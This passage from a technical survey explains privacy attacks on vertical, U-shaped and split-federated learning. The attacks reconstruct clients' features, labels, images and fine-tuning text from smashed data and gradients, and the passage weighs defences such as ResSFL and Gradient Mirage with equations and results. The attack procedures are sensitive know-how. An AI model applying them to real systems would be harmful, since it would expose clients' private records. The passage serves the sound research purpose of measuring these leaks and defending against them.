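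Luo and colleagues tested the parts of the attack on logistic regression with data from a bank's marketing campaign, hiding 40% of the columns. The full attack had an error of 0.122, against 0.171 when the generator didn't receive the bank's own columns. Fitting each customer's features directly, without a generator, gave 0.286, which is worse than random guessing (0.246). The attack halves the error of random guessing, but part of that error comes from the scatter of the guesses themselves. Always guessing 0.5 would score between 0.16 and 0.18, and the attack's error is a quarter to a third lower than that.

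The average also hides differences between columns. The bank recovers the retailer's columns much more accurately when they correlate strongly with its own columns or with the scores. Rounding the scores doesn't prevent this, because their overall pattern survives. *PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) disguises the scores but keeps their order, and reports up to 30 times the reconstruction error of the strongest competing defence. This defence can protect the retailer only if the bank doesn't compute the scores itself.

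### Inverting the smashed data

Ordinary split learning also gives the bank the retailer's smashed data. UIFV, an attack by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *UIFV*, uses these and requires neither gradients nor the head's weights. The bank trains an inverse network q to minimise ‖q(z) − x‖², then applies it to the smashed data of real customers. To train q, it needs examples of inputs x together with the smashed data z that they produce. Yang and colleagues consider four ways to get them:

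| Version | What the bank must have | Bank marketing | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Similar records, and the retailer's head to run them on | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Data passive | Similar records with labels | 95.7% | 80.8% | 96.0% |
| Isolated query | The head to run made-up records on, and the column names | 66.2% | 94.8% | 44.3% |
| Stealth | A few of the retailer's real records | 90.1% | 72.8% | 93.8% |
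| Random guessing | – | 21.0% | 11.1% | 13.9% |

The percentages are the share of features recovered correctly when each party held half of the columns. A category must match exactly, but a number counts as correct if it is within a tenth of the column's range. In a column with a few huge payments and many small ones, almost any low guess would count as correct. The figures for categories are therefore more reliable, and the data-passive version still recovered 81% to 99% of the categories.

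The two query versions assume that the bank can run the retailer's head on records it chooses. Yang and colleagues call this reasonable in vertical learning, but *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu and Han, 2024) identifies the attacker's inability to choose the other party's inputs as the main restriction on such attacks. The bank normally sends a customer number, and the retailer looks up the features. A bank that follows the protocol is therefore more likely to use one of the other two versions.

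In the data-passive version, the bank trains a stand-in head to work with the body, much as PCAT does for images, and uses it to produce the smashed data for q. It also needs the other parties' outputs for the same records. In the stealth version, the bank doesn't train a stand-in. It obtains a few real records, for instance through an employee of the retailer, and pairs them with the smashed data it already has. Very few records may be enough. With CIFAR-10 images cut in half, eight leaked examples gave a structural similarity of 0.74, and 64 gave 0.81.

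Noise protected against some versions of the attack better than others. At the highest level of Gaussian noise on the marketing data, the stealth version's accuracy fell to 19%, but the data-passive version still reached 89%. On the credit data, the same noise level stopped the stealth version but left the query version with 98% accuracy.

More recent work still treats this as a threat. *BVFLMSP* (2026), a system for predicting patient survival, considers an attack in which the server uses public data to train stand-in heads and a decoder. *CausShield* (2026) splits the smashed data and sends only the part that causally determines the prediction, which tries to remove the information an attacker would target.

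### VFLRecon: features from a party's own updates

A feature holder gets no smashed data from its peers, but the gradient it receives depends on their features. In the small medical network from earlier, the radiology centre received a gradient of 1. If the laboratory's blood value had been 0 instead of 1, the centre would have received 5.

VFLRecon exploits this dependence. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (not the group behind SDAR) present the attack in *Vulnerabilities of Data Protection in Vertical Federated Learning Training and Countermeasures*. The attacker can be any party with a head and follows the protocol throughout.

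1. It obtains some complete records, with every party's features and the labels, and trains its own copy of the whole system on them.
2. At each training step, it notes its head's weights and outputs before and after the update, the gradient, and its own features.
3. It trains a reconstruction network to predict the other parties' features, or the labels, from these notes.
4. During the real training, it feeds the same measurements from its real head into this network.

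On the advertising dataset Criteo, an attacker with half of the features inferred 92% of the labels and recovered the other features with a mean squared error of 0.05, even though encrypted aggregation hid the feature holders' smashed data from the label holder. Without encryption, the figures were 91% and 0.07. Encryption makes little difference because each party still has to learn how to update its own head, and the attack uses only that information from the real training run.

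The attacker needs to know the architecture of the whole model and to have complete records, about 1,000 in most of the tests. Zhu and colleagues suggest buying the records, or making them up and using the finished model to label them. The second method isn't available during the first training run, because there is no finished model yet.

The baseline for VFLRecon, which predicts from the attacker's own columns, is also weak. On Criteo, it scored 55% on the labels and 0.19 on the features. On CIFAR-10, its error was 0.23, whereas a plain grey square's would be about 0.06 if the pixels run from 0 to 1. VFLRecon's error on CIFAR-10 was 0.03 to 0.04, which beats the grey square by much less than it beats the baseline.

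### Can a dense first layer hide the features?

*Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection* (Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues, 2024) argues that the right architecture can stop feature reconstruction without any added defence. The paper starts with a head that has one dense layer, in which every output depends on every input. If X is the table of private features, with one row per customer, and W is the matrix of the layer's weights, then the smashed data are Z = XW.

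Their first lemma states that if such a head trains by ordinary gradient descent, infinitely many pairs of data and starting weights produce the same smashed data at every step. Let U be any orthogonal matrix, which means a rotation or reflection, so that UUᵀ = I. Replace X by XU and the starting weights W₁ by UᵀW₁. At the first step,

$$(XU)(U^{\top}W_1) = XW_1,$$

so the server receives the same Z and returns the same gradient G. With step size γ, the new weights are

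$$U^{\top}W_1 - \gamma\,(XU)^{\top}G = U^{\top}(W_1 - \gamma X^{\top}G) = U^{\top}W_2.$$

These are the ordinary new weights, turned in the same way, so the second step also matches, and so does every later one.

For example, if a customer's features are (2, 1) and the model's weights are (3, 2), the output is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. A quarter turn changes the features to (−1, 2) and the weights to (−2, 3), and the output is still 8. If the server returns a gradient of 1 and the step size is 0.1, both versions output 7.5 after the update, so the server can't use these messages to tell the two customers apart.

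If the bank knows that nobody makes a negative number of purchases, it can rule out the second customer. Semenov and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma protects the data only from a server with no such prior knowledge. A bank usually has some, and Luo and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the label holder knows the names, types and value ranges of the other party's columns. Yes-or-no columns are especially exposed, because almost any rotation turns zeros and ones into other numbers, which the bank can rule out. *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (2024) cites a proof that recovering features in general is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known, although a search can recover yes-or-no features. A few leaked records increase the risk further, because with as many independent records as there are columns, the bank can solve Z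 = XW for the weights.

A second lemma shows that even a malicious server that sends false gradients and knows the starting weights can't determine X without prior knowledge if the client first multiplies its data by a secret, fixed orthogonal matrix. A third lemma extends the ambiguity to deeper heads, but only for the activations just before a linear cut layer, not for the original inputs. The messages no longer match exactly with Adam, a common training method that scales each weight's step separately. Semenov and colleagues instead analyse Adam's convergence under additional assumptions.

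That dense layers protect the inputs in practice is therefore a hypothesis, which they tested on images by running UnSplit against one-layer heads. With dense heads, UnSplit matched the smashed data almost perfectly, with an error of 3 × 10⁻⁸ on handwritten digits, but recovered the wrong images, as the lemma predicts. The joint model's accuracy fell by less than one point on digits and clothing, and by about four on CIFAR-10. The two measures of image quality gave conflicting results on clothing. Pixel error was lower for the dense head (0.19 against 0.37), which suggests weaker protection, but the other measure, which compares the overall statistics of the original and recovered images, suggested that the dense head was safer. On CIFAR-10, the dense head looked safer by pixel error and less safe by the other measure.

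Feature-space hijacking also failed against dense heads, but the lemma doesn't explain this failure because the attacker has prior knowledge from public images. Semenov and colleagues found that the adversarial training collapsed and mapped the private images to just a few classes. A better training method might avoid this collapse.

They tested no tabular data and no attack like UIFV. In Yang and colleagues' tests on tabular data, the heads had three dense layers, and the data-passive version of UIFV still recovered 81% to 96% of the features. Dense layers are therefore not a reliable defense for a retailer against a bank that has similar records.

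### What record matching reveals before training

Private set intersection has already shown both parties which people they have in common, so even a head that hid every column wouldn't hide whose records the retailer has. Yu and Han point out that a membership inference attack, which tests whether someone's record was in the training data, is pointless here because matching "inevitably reveals" the answer to insiders.

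Vertical training doesn't always have to reveal which customers the two parties share. In *Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) train on everyone who appears in either dataset. Each party scrambles the identifiers with its own secret keys, so that a person gets the same code whichever party's list they came from. Each party can find its own customers among the codes but can't see which of them the other party also has. The retailer sends the smashed data of a random real customer when a code in the batch belongs to someone it doesn't know. If the bank doesn't know the person, it uses the label "no".

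The matching protocol still reveals the size of each dataset and of the overlap. A party that submitted a list of one person could tell from the size of the overlap whether the other party had that person. Training also takes more computation. If each party has a million customers and they share 200,000, the model trains on 1.8 million people instead of 200,000, many of them with made-up features or labels. These made-up values also distort the predicted probabilities, which the parties then have to correct.

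The made-up labels create another leak if the retailer can infer labels from gradients. Since every made-up label is "no", any customer for whom the retailer infers a "yes" must be in the bank's records.

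## U-shaped split learning: how the server infers labels it is never sent

A clinic that owns both its scans and its diagnoses can avoid uploading the diagnoses by running the last layers of the network itself. In this U-shaped configuration, the server runs only the body and never receives a label. However, it still receives the smashed data from the head and controls the body, which it trains on the clinic's patient data. It also receives the gradient that the clinic's tail sends back for each patient, which a vanilla server doesn't get.

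At the second cut, the server is in the same position as the retailer in vertical learning. It sends a row of numbers for each example and gets back a gradient that depends on the label. Label attacks from vertical learning can therefore work here too. The server doesn't have the inputs, so its task is harder than the retailer's. But the tail is usually much shorter than the body of the bank's model, because clients choose split learning to avoid heavy computation, and a shorter tail makes labels easier to infer from the gradient.

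### The gradient from a one-layer tail

Let a be the body's output for one example. The simplest tail is a single linear layer, a matrix W with one row w_k for each class. It computes the scores s = Wa, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities p_k = e^{s_k} / Σ_j e^{s_j}. If c is the true class, the loss is

$$L = -\ln p_c = -s_c + \ln\sum_j e^{s_j}, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k - y_k,$$

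where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. This extends the yes-or-no formula to any number of classes. The chain rule then gives the message that the server receives:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = W^{\top}(p - y) = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_c.$$

The gradient is the average of the rows of W, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the row of the true class.

Suppose there are three diagnoses, the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the body outputs (1, 0). The scores are 1, 0 and −1, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The clinic then sends one of three gradients:

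| True diagnosis | Gradient sent to the server |
|---|---|
| First | (−0.425, 0.155) |
| Second | (0.575, −0.845) |
| Third | (1.575, 1.155) |

The server produced the activation vector a itself, so if it also knows W, it can compute all three possible gradients and see which one arrived. The gradients for two classes always differ by the difference between their rows of W, so the server can tell them apart unless the rows are identical.

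Without W, the server can't compute the candidates, but it can still group the gradients by class with Liu and Lyu's clustering attack.

A malicious server could make the groups exact. If it sent the tail the same vector for every example, the tail would output the same probabilities each time, and the gradient would take only one value per class. This follows from the chain rule for a tail of any depth, as long as the tail processes each example separately and without randomness. The joint model wouldn't learn anything from such a batch, so a client that tracked its loss might notice. The client can do this because it computes the loss in the U-shape, unlike in the vanilla configuration.

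### UnSplit: trying every label

Erdoğan and colleagues include a label attack in UnSplit, their attack on the client's inputs. The server knows the architecture of the tail but not its weights. It makes up a surrogate tail h̃ with random weights, tries every possible label on it, and keeps the label whose gradient is closest to the one from the client:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_{\tilde y}\ \mathrm{MSE}\left(\frac{\partial L(h(a),y)}{\partial \theta_h},\ \frac{\partial L(\tilde h(a),\tilde y)}{\partial \tilde\theta_h}\right).$$

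Here θ_h denotes the tail's weights. With a one-layer tail and gradients from single examples, the attack inferred every label correctly. The server can then train its surrogate on these labels to get a tail that works as well as the client's.

A surrogate with random weights is good enough because the formula compares gradients with respect to the tail's weights. For a linear layer, these gradients are (p − y)aᵀ, which depends on W only through the probabilities. In the example above, if the second diagnosis is correct, p − y is (0.665, −0.755, 0.090). An untrained surrogate gives each diagnosis a probability of about a third, so the squared distance to the client's gradient is 3.02 for the first label, 0.18 for the second and 1.87 for the third. If a surrogate gives all classes equal probability, the correct label always has the smallest distance. The server could even infer the label without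 a surrogate, because only the true class has a negative entry in p − y.

In a U-shaped system, however, the client updates the tail itself and has no reason to send the gradient of the tail's weights. It sends Wᵀ(p − y), and a surrogate with random rows produces candidate gradients unrelated to the real ones. The perfect score therefore applies only if the client sends more than the protocol requires or the server has a good copy of W. This may be why UnSplit's label attack did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 when Kariyappa and Qureshi tested it in vertical learning.

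A deeper tail makes the attack harder still. The gradient becomes Jᵀ(p − y), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the body's output. With one layer, J is W for every example. With several layers, J depends on all the tail's weights and changes from example to example, so the server needs a good copy of every layer. Erdoğan and colleagues report no label results for deeper tails. But the gradient still depends on p − y, so the added layers protect the labels only as long as the server can't approximate those layers.

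### SDAR with a second simulator

SDAR, the passive attack that trains a stand-in for the head, also has a U-shaped version. Zhu and colleagues add a second simulator, h̃, for the tail. With its body g frozen, the server trains both simulators to lower the classification loss of h̃(g(f̃(X′))) on its own labelled images X′. The discriminators and the decoder work as before, except that they no longer receive the private labels. To infer those labels, the server passes the real smashed data Z through its body and the simulated tail:

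$$\hat Y = \tilde h\big(g(Z)\big).$$

With trainable networks on both sides of the frozen body, the simulators can easily overfit to the server's own images again. Zhu and colleagues therefore corrupt some of the server's labels on purpose. Each time an image comes up, its label y′ becomes

$$\tilde y' = \begin{cases} y' & \text{with probability } 1-q,\\ \text{a label drawn at random} & \text{with probability } q.\end{cases}$$

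For CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, q is 0.2. A random draw can also pick the correct label, so each image has its true label 82% of the time. Memorising an image's label from one pass doesn't help in the next, when the label may be different. Over many passes, only learning the general connection between images and classes reliably lowers the loss.

When Zhu and colleagues left out the random flipping, label accuracy fell sharply, in the worst case almost to zero. Accuracy below chance suggests that the simulators had mixed up the classes rather than just failed to learn them. This can happen because nothing in the U-shape fixes which body output means "cat". The first simulator could turn the server's cat images into smashed data that the body treats as dogs, and the second could learn to label the resulting output "cat". The two errors would cancel on the server's own images but not on the client's.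 The vanilla configuration rules this out because the body itself outputs the class scores.

The table gives averages over five runs on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20. The split level is the number of building blocks in the client's head.

| | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels inferred by SDAR | 98.6% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| Labels inferred by PCAT | 88.7% | 58.1% | 21.3% | 15.5% |
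| Image error of SDAR, U-shaped | 0.0085 | 0.0120 | 0.0138 | 0.0247 |
| Image error of SDAR, vanilla | 0.0084 | 0.0118 | 0.0140 | 0.0212 |

At level 7, PCAT, the earlier attack that trains a stand-in without discriminators, had label accuracy close to the 10% that guessing would give. Its results also varied greatly between runs. SDAR's label accuracy didn't fall with depth. Its image errors were nearly the same as in the vanilla configuration, so moving the labels to the client did little to protect the inputs. If the label is obvious from the picture, the reconstructed image would reveal it anyway.

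With more classes, SDAR inferred fewer labels:

- On CIFAR-100, it inferred 74% to 75% of labels, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 37% to 42%.
- On STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, it inferred 92% to 98%.

PCAT matched it in one case, the shallowest cut on CIFAR-100 with a version of the network that has no shortcut connections between layers.

The test conditions favoured the server. As in the main vanilla test, the server had as many labelled images as the client. Zhu and colleagues tried several settings for each dataset, reported the best, and restarted the few runs that failed to converge. A real server doesn't have the true labels needed to compare settings this way, although it could judge each run by its reconstructed images. Zhu and colleagues expect their vanilla findings on smaller image collections to carry over to the U-shape but give no separate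 numbers for it.

### What the trained body reveals

The server's simulators never train on the client's private images, yet together with the trained body they classify 98% of those images correctly. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the body leaks information about the client's data. The high accuracy supports them, because a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way classifies only about 91% of unseen images correctly. To reach 98%, the attacker must be benefiting from layers that trained on the client's images.

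The client's head is also a source of label information. The server infers labels from h̃(g(Z)), where Z is the output of the client's real head, trained on the same pictures with the same labels. The head and body together have already learned to separate the classes, and the tail mostly matches each group to its label. In these experiments, the tail kept by the client consisted of an averaging step and one layer with 650 parameters, so the server had access to nearly everything the network had learned about the labels.

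Zhu and colleagues attribute PCAT's decline at deeper cuts to the smaller body, which contains less information about the private data, but that can't be the whole explanation. SDAR used the same body at level 7 and still inferred 98.7% of labels, so PCAT's simulators evidently failed to extract information that the body contained.

The SDAR attack uses the tail's gradient only to update the body, as the protocol requires, so a client can't stop the attack directly by distorting that gradient. The client would have to distort it so much that the body no longer learned to separate the classes, which would also make the joint model worse. A longer tail seems a more promising defence, because the body's output would be less separated by class, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test one.

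### When the labels are the text

In language-model fine-tuning, the labels are the private text shifted by one token (a word or part of a word), so anyone who recovers them has the whole text except its first token. The U-shape is therefore the natural choice for this task, because it keeps the labels on the client. But the client's tail still sends its gradient to the server, which gives the server a direct way to recover the text.

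A server can't try every label here as UnSplit does. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and the layers of the tail mix information between positions, so the gradient at one position also depends on labels further along. Miao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Mirage*, describe an attack that searches gradually instead:

1. For each position in the text, the server invents a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
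2. It runs its own copy of the tail on the body's output, using these probabilities as labels, and computes the gradient at the cut.
3. It measures the mismatch with the client's gradient, adjusts the probabilities to reduce it, and repeats.
4. It takes the most probable token at each position.

Gradient-matching attacks on federated learning have to search for the inputs and labels together, using one gradient that combines the whole batch. The U-shaped server has an easier problem because it already knows the tail's inputs, so it needs to find only the labels and can solve for each text in the batch separately. The texts are linked only by the total number of tokens over which the client averages the loss. The server knows this number because it needs to know which positions are padding to run the body.

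The server also needs a copy of the tail. In fine-tuning it usually has one, because clients usually start from a pretrained language model, which is often public or comes from the server's operator. The client's tail changes during fine-tuning, so the server's copy is slightly out of date, but it still has the same architecture and similar weights.

Miao and colleagues tested the attack on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B. The client held the first six layers and the last five. The researchers fine-tuned each model for 600 steps on programming instructions, mathematics problems or questions about everyday physics, and ran the attack every 50 steps. They scored the recovered text against the original with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording appears in the same order in both and is 1 for a perfect match. Without a defence, the average score was between 0.98 and 1.00 for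 every model and dataset.

The tail in this experiment was much deeper than the one-layer tail that UnSplit attacked, but the server still recovered almost everything. The extra layers offered no protection because the server had nearly the right weights for them.

The length of the gradient mattered as well as its direction. When the server compared only directions, the scores fell to between 0.38 and 0.72.

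In instruction fine-tuning, clients often compute the loss only on the answer. Miao and colleagues show examples in which the attack still recovered the answers well but the questions poorly, though they give no scores for this case. Leaving the question out of the loss therefore seems to hide it from this attack, but the question still passes through the head, and the server can try to recover it from the smashed data.

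Public weights also help attackers against other kinds of models. Wang, Zhu and Li (2025) study U-shaped fine-tuning of an image generator in *Unraveling Elevated Data Leakage in Split Learning for Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion Models*. A user may fine-tune the generator on three to five private photographs, so the server can hardly collect similar data or train an attack model over a long run, as hijacking and PCAT require. But the server can use the pretrained head as its copy of the client's head. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models leak considerably more than the image classifiers in earlier studies. One reason is that the generator's later blocks need the outputs of earlier ones, so the client has to send several sets of activations instead of one.

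### Text from the smashed data

The server can also try to recover the text from the data it exchanges with the head. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* measures how much text an attacker recovers from the smashed data alone, and how much more it recovers with the gradients that return to the head. The experiment splits the network into two parts, with no separate tail on the client, but it still applies to the U-shape because a U-shaped server receives the same kind of smashed data and computes the same gradient for the head. A U-shaped server also has the body's weights and the tail's gradient, which the attacker in this study lacks, so it could do at least as well on the same model.

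The study cut GPT-2, which has twelve layers, after its third or sixth layer. The texts were 32-token passages from Wikipedia articles. The client's model trained on 128 passages, and the attacker had to reconstruct 256 others. It had 32 public passages and a copy of the head, either the public version or the client's fine-tuned one. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker runs the public passages through its copy of the head and fits a linear map from the smashed data back to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.
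2. For each position in a private passage, it applies the map and lists the 32 tokens whose embeddings are closest to the result.
3. If it also has the gradients, it replaces half of the list with tokens that the gradient suggests. The gradient at each position contains a trace of the next token, since that is the label.
4. It builds the text from left to right, runs each candidate through its copy of the head, and keeps the two partial texts whose activations best match the observed ones.

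Both versions of the attack test the same number of candidates, so using the gradients can help only by improving the candidates. The table shows averages over two attack runs on each of ten trained models.

| Cut after layer | Copy of the head | Tokens, activations only | Tokens, with gradients | Whole passages, activations only | Whole passages, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Public | 97.4% | 98.3% | 43.1% | 55.5% |
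| 3 | Fine-tuned | 97.8% | 98.7% | 51.4% | 66.1% |
| 6 | Public | 94.2% | 97.4% | 13.7% | 37.8% |
| 6 | Fine-tuned | 94.8% | 98.3% | 20.2% | 58.6% |

The attacker can recover nearly all the tokens from the smashed data alone. At the deeper cut with the public copy, adding the gradients raises token accuracy by only about three percentage points but almost triples the share of passages reconstructed without error. This is largely because an error-free passage requires all 32 tokens to be right. If errors were independent, an attacker with 94.2% of tokens right would get all 32 right about 15% of the time, and one with 97.4% right about 43% of the time. The measured shares are close to these.

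Whole-passage recovery understates the leak. At the deeper cut with the public copy, the first token was wrong in nearly half of the reconstructions. The first token is not the label for any earlier position, so the gradient can't help recover it. In about a third of these cases, the only difference was a space before the word, which doesn't affect what an attacker can read.

Two controls confirm that the gain comes from the content of the gradients. When the attacker used the gradient of a different passage, or filled half of its list with random tokens, it recovered about 93.9% of tokens, slightly fewer than with no gradient. A damaged gradient still helped the attacker, which recovered 96.8% of tokens when the added noise was as strong as the gradient and 96.4% when the gradient was rounded to four bits. These tests changed only what the attacker saw, not the training.

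The public copy of the head recovered tokens nearly as well as the fine-tuned one. But the client had trained on only 128 short passages, so its head can't have moved far from the public version. Longer fine-tuning might widen the gap. The model was also small, and the results could differ for larger models or longer passages.

The study also tested secret mixup, a defence in which the client sends a blend of 75% of the true activation and 25% of a decoy from earlier training data. The attacker could then reconstruct at most 1.5% of passages exactly, but it still recovered 83% to 91% of tokens and at least 94% of the numbers in the text. Names were safer, with 48% to 66% recovered. Counting only exact reconstructions would therefore miss most of the exposed text. The defence also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, by 27% to 32%.

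### Gradient Mirage: a gradient that fits no text

Miao and colleagues designed Gradient Mirage to close the route through the tail. The attack assumes that the client's gradient comes from the ordinary loss over the whole text. With Gradient Mirage, the client computes two losses. It uses the ordinary one to train its tail and sends the server a gradient from a different one:

$$\mathcal{L}_S = \frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t\,\alpha_t\,\ell_t.$$

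Here ℓ_t is the loss for token t. The mask m_t is 1 for tokens that count toward the total loss and 0 for the rest. The client changes the mask from step to step and includes a mix of tokens that are easy and hard to predict. It always includes the last five tokens, because a run of zeros at the end of the gradient would show the server that a mask was in use. The weight α_t is a random number between 1,500 and 2,000, which disguises the gradient's magnitude.

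The client then keeps the gradient's length but replaces its direction with a random one that tends to lie near the original. The server trains the body on the result and passes a gradient back to the head as usual. The client divides that gradient by 1,750, the average weight, before it updates the head.

The table gives the results for the programming instructions at the stricter of two privacy settings. The last column shows what the client could achieve by training only its tail, without any gradient leaving the client.

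| Model | ROUGE-L, no defence | ROUGE-L, defended | Perplexity, no defence | Perplexity, defended | Perplexity, only the tail trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.00 | 0.20 | 4.44 | 4.45 | 4.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.99 | 0.10 | 4.73 | 4.82 | 4.96 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 1.00 | 0.07 | 4.38 | 5.30 | 5.44 |

Across all three datasets, the attack's score fell to 0.03–0.21 at this setting and 0.07–0.45 at the looser one. Simpler defences did worse. Deleting 70% to 80% of the gradient values left scores of 0.79–1.00. Ordinary differentially private noise stopped the attack only at levels that made training unstable.

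How much the defense hurts performance depends heavily on the model. The effect was negligible for Llama-3, but DeepSeek's perplexity rose by 15% to 21%. On the programming instructions, the defended DeepSeek model was hardly better than one whose client had trained only the tail and sent no gradient.

Llama-3 may have lost little performance partly because the server's layers had little to learn. At the looser setting, freezing them raised perplexity by only 0.6% to 1.4%. Performance would probably drop more on a task that required these layers to change more, because the gradient they receive is mostly noise. If the client perturbs each token's gradient separately, the stricter setting gives an average cosine of only about 0.12 between the true and released gradient directions in these models' 4,096 dimensions.

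The formal guarantee behind the random direction is also weak at these settings. At the stricter setting, it allows a released direction to be up to about 7,600 times more likely under one true gradient than under another that is one degree away, and this limit grows with the angle between them. The evidence that Gradient Mirage protects the text therefore comes from the failed attacks and depends on how strong those attacks were.

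Miao and colleagues tested an attacker that knows about the random weights and tries to estimate their overall scale. It did no better than the ordinary attack, scoring 0.21 against 0.20. But this attacker doesn't seem to have found the scale. If it had, its success wouldn't depend on the average weight, yet its score fell from 0.36 at an average of 100 to 0.18 at an average of 4,000. A server that knows the published settings could divide the gradient by 1,750, as the client does, leaving each weight off by at most a seventh. Without the random weights, the attack scored 0.71 instead of 0.35 at the looser setting, so a better-informed attacker might recover much more than the main results suggest. An attacker could also try to infer the mask along with the labels, which they didn't test.

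Gradient Mirage also leaves the smashed data unprotected. The client still sends the output of its first six layers for every token, and the server has the public weights of those layers. In the GPT-2 experiment, this was enough to recover 94% of tokens without any gradient. The Llama and DeepSeek models are much larger, so the figure may not hold for them, but nothing in the defence would lower it. A client that fine-tunes a language model on private text therefore has to protect the head's output as well, for example with one of the U-shaped protocols that encrypt it.

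## Split-federated learning: what the second server and the shared head expose

In split-federated learning, Thapa and colleagues keep the smashed data on the main server and the heads on the fed server, so that neither has everything it needs to recover a client's inputs. Their privacy claim assumes, as they state in an appendix, that both servers are honest-but-curious and that no server or client colludes with another. They have in mind hospitals that trust the platform before training starts and leave if it has malicious clients or servers. But if the fed server secretly gives the main server a copy of the head, the hospitals still receive the same messages as before, so they have no reason to leave.

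Even without collusion, the main server can train a substitute for the head, as in the vanilla configuration. Thapa and colleagues think the server is highly unlikely to infer the inputs if the head's fully connected layers have enough nodes, though they acknowledge that small heads are more exposed. SDAR and FORA have since recovered recognisable images without access to the head. Keeping the servers separate therefore withholds only the head's exact weights. Having those weights makes the attack much simpler, and they are not hard to get.

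### How the main server can get the head

Every client receives the averaged head, so one dishonest client is enough. Pham, Phan and colleagues (2022), in *Split Learning without Local Weight Sharing To Enhance Client-side Data Privacy*, describe two ways for a client and the server to work together:

- The client trains a decoder on its own records and its own copy of the head. The server then gives it other clients' smashed data to decode.
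- The server sends the client sample inputs, gets back the head's outputs and trains the decoder itself. The client never has to reveal the weights.

The server can also join the training as a client with its own data. *ResSFL* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2022) therefore assumes that the server always knows the head.

Later systems often have no second server. One server both runs the body and averages the heads in ResSFL, *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, and *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). That server can get the head without colluding with another party. Thapa and colleagues require the heads to be encrypted in this case, but a server that controls a client still gets the head, because clients have to decrypt the average to train.

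### Inversion with a known head

An attacker that knows the head f can treat reconstruction as ordinary supervised learning. It runs its own images x_aux through f and trains a decoder G to reverse the process:

$$G = \arg\min_{G}\ \mathrm{MSE}\big(G(f(x_{aux})),\,x_{aux}\big), \qquad \hat x = G(z).$$

The attacker can make as many training pairs as it has images. It needs no labels, false gradients or discriminators. The quality of the result depends mainly on how much detail the head passes on and how closely the attacker's images resemble the private ones.

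Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with VGG-11, an 11-layer image network, with two layers on the client. Their server trained its decoder on held-out pictures from the same collection and recovered the private ones with a mean squared error of 0.005, compared with about 0.07 for a plain grey square. Deeper heads gave limited protection. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023), a later study, reports an error on CIFAR-10 of 0.011 with six layers on the client and 0.022 with seven.

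Wang and colleagues search for the inputs instead of training a decoder. Their attack starts from invented images and adjusts them until they reproduce both the smashed data and the gradients from the client's head update. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, they report complete reconstruction when clients use no defence, and they illustrate this with sample pictures.

The simplest remedy is to stop sharing heads. In the scheme of Pham and colleagues, each client keeps its own head and trains it with the common body. This reduced leakage, measured by structural similarity, by up to 50%, with accuracy comparable to ordinary split learning. A colluding client can then reveal only its own head. But the server could still build a stand-in for the victim's head, and SDAR appeared only after their study.

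### Training the head to resist inversion

ResSFL keeps the shared head but makes it harder to invert. During training, a simulated attacker D tries to reconstruct the images from the head's output, and the head learns to make this difficult. If R measures the structural similarity between the reconstruction and the original, the training solves

$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \max_{D}\ \ \ell\big(g(f(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda\,R\big(D(f(x)),\,x\big).$$

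Narrow bottleneck layers also reduce the information in the smashed data. A strong simulated attacker requires over three times as much computation as the head itself, which is too much for a small client. The defence also takes time to develop, while the server can store smashed data from the first pass onwards and attack whichever is weakest. Li and colleagues therefore have a trusted expert with a powerful computer first train a resistant head on public data. The clients then adapt this head to their own task against a much weaker simulated attacker, which increases their computation by about 27%.

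The table compares ResSFL with the strongest tested setting of each earlier defence, on CIFAR-100 with a two-layer head. A higher error means better protection. The simple decoder is the smallest of four that Li and colleagues tried.

| Defence | Model accuracy | Error, simple decoder | Error, best decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | – | 0.005 |
| Random noise | 58.4% | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Dropping random activations | 57.8% | 0.012 | 0.009 |
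| Removing the smaller activations | 50.4% | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Noise designed to fool a decoder | 62.0% | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Penalty on correlation with the input | 62.1% | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| Bottleneck layers alone | 58.0% | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| ResSFL | 67.5% | 0.072 | 0.050 |

The correlation penalty looks effective against the simple decoder, but the best decoder's error is less than half as large. A defence tested only against a small decoder may therefore be much weaker than it seems.

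ResSFL's error of 0.050 is close to that of the grey square, but the recovered images still had a structural similarity of 0.547 to the originals, so much of their structure probably survived. The defence also depends on the public data used to train the expert. When the expert trained on CIFAR-100 and the clients on CIFAR-10, the error was only 0.004. With CIFAR-10 as the public data and faces as the private data, the error was 0.021, and accuracy fell from 82% to 65%.

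### What the fed server learns on its own

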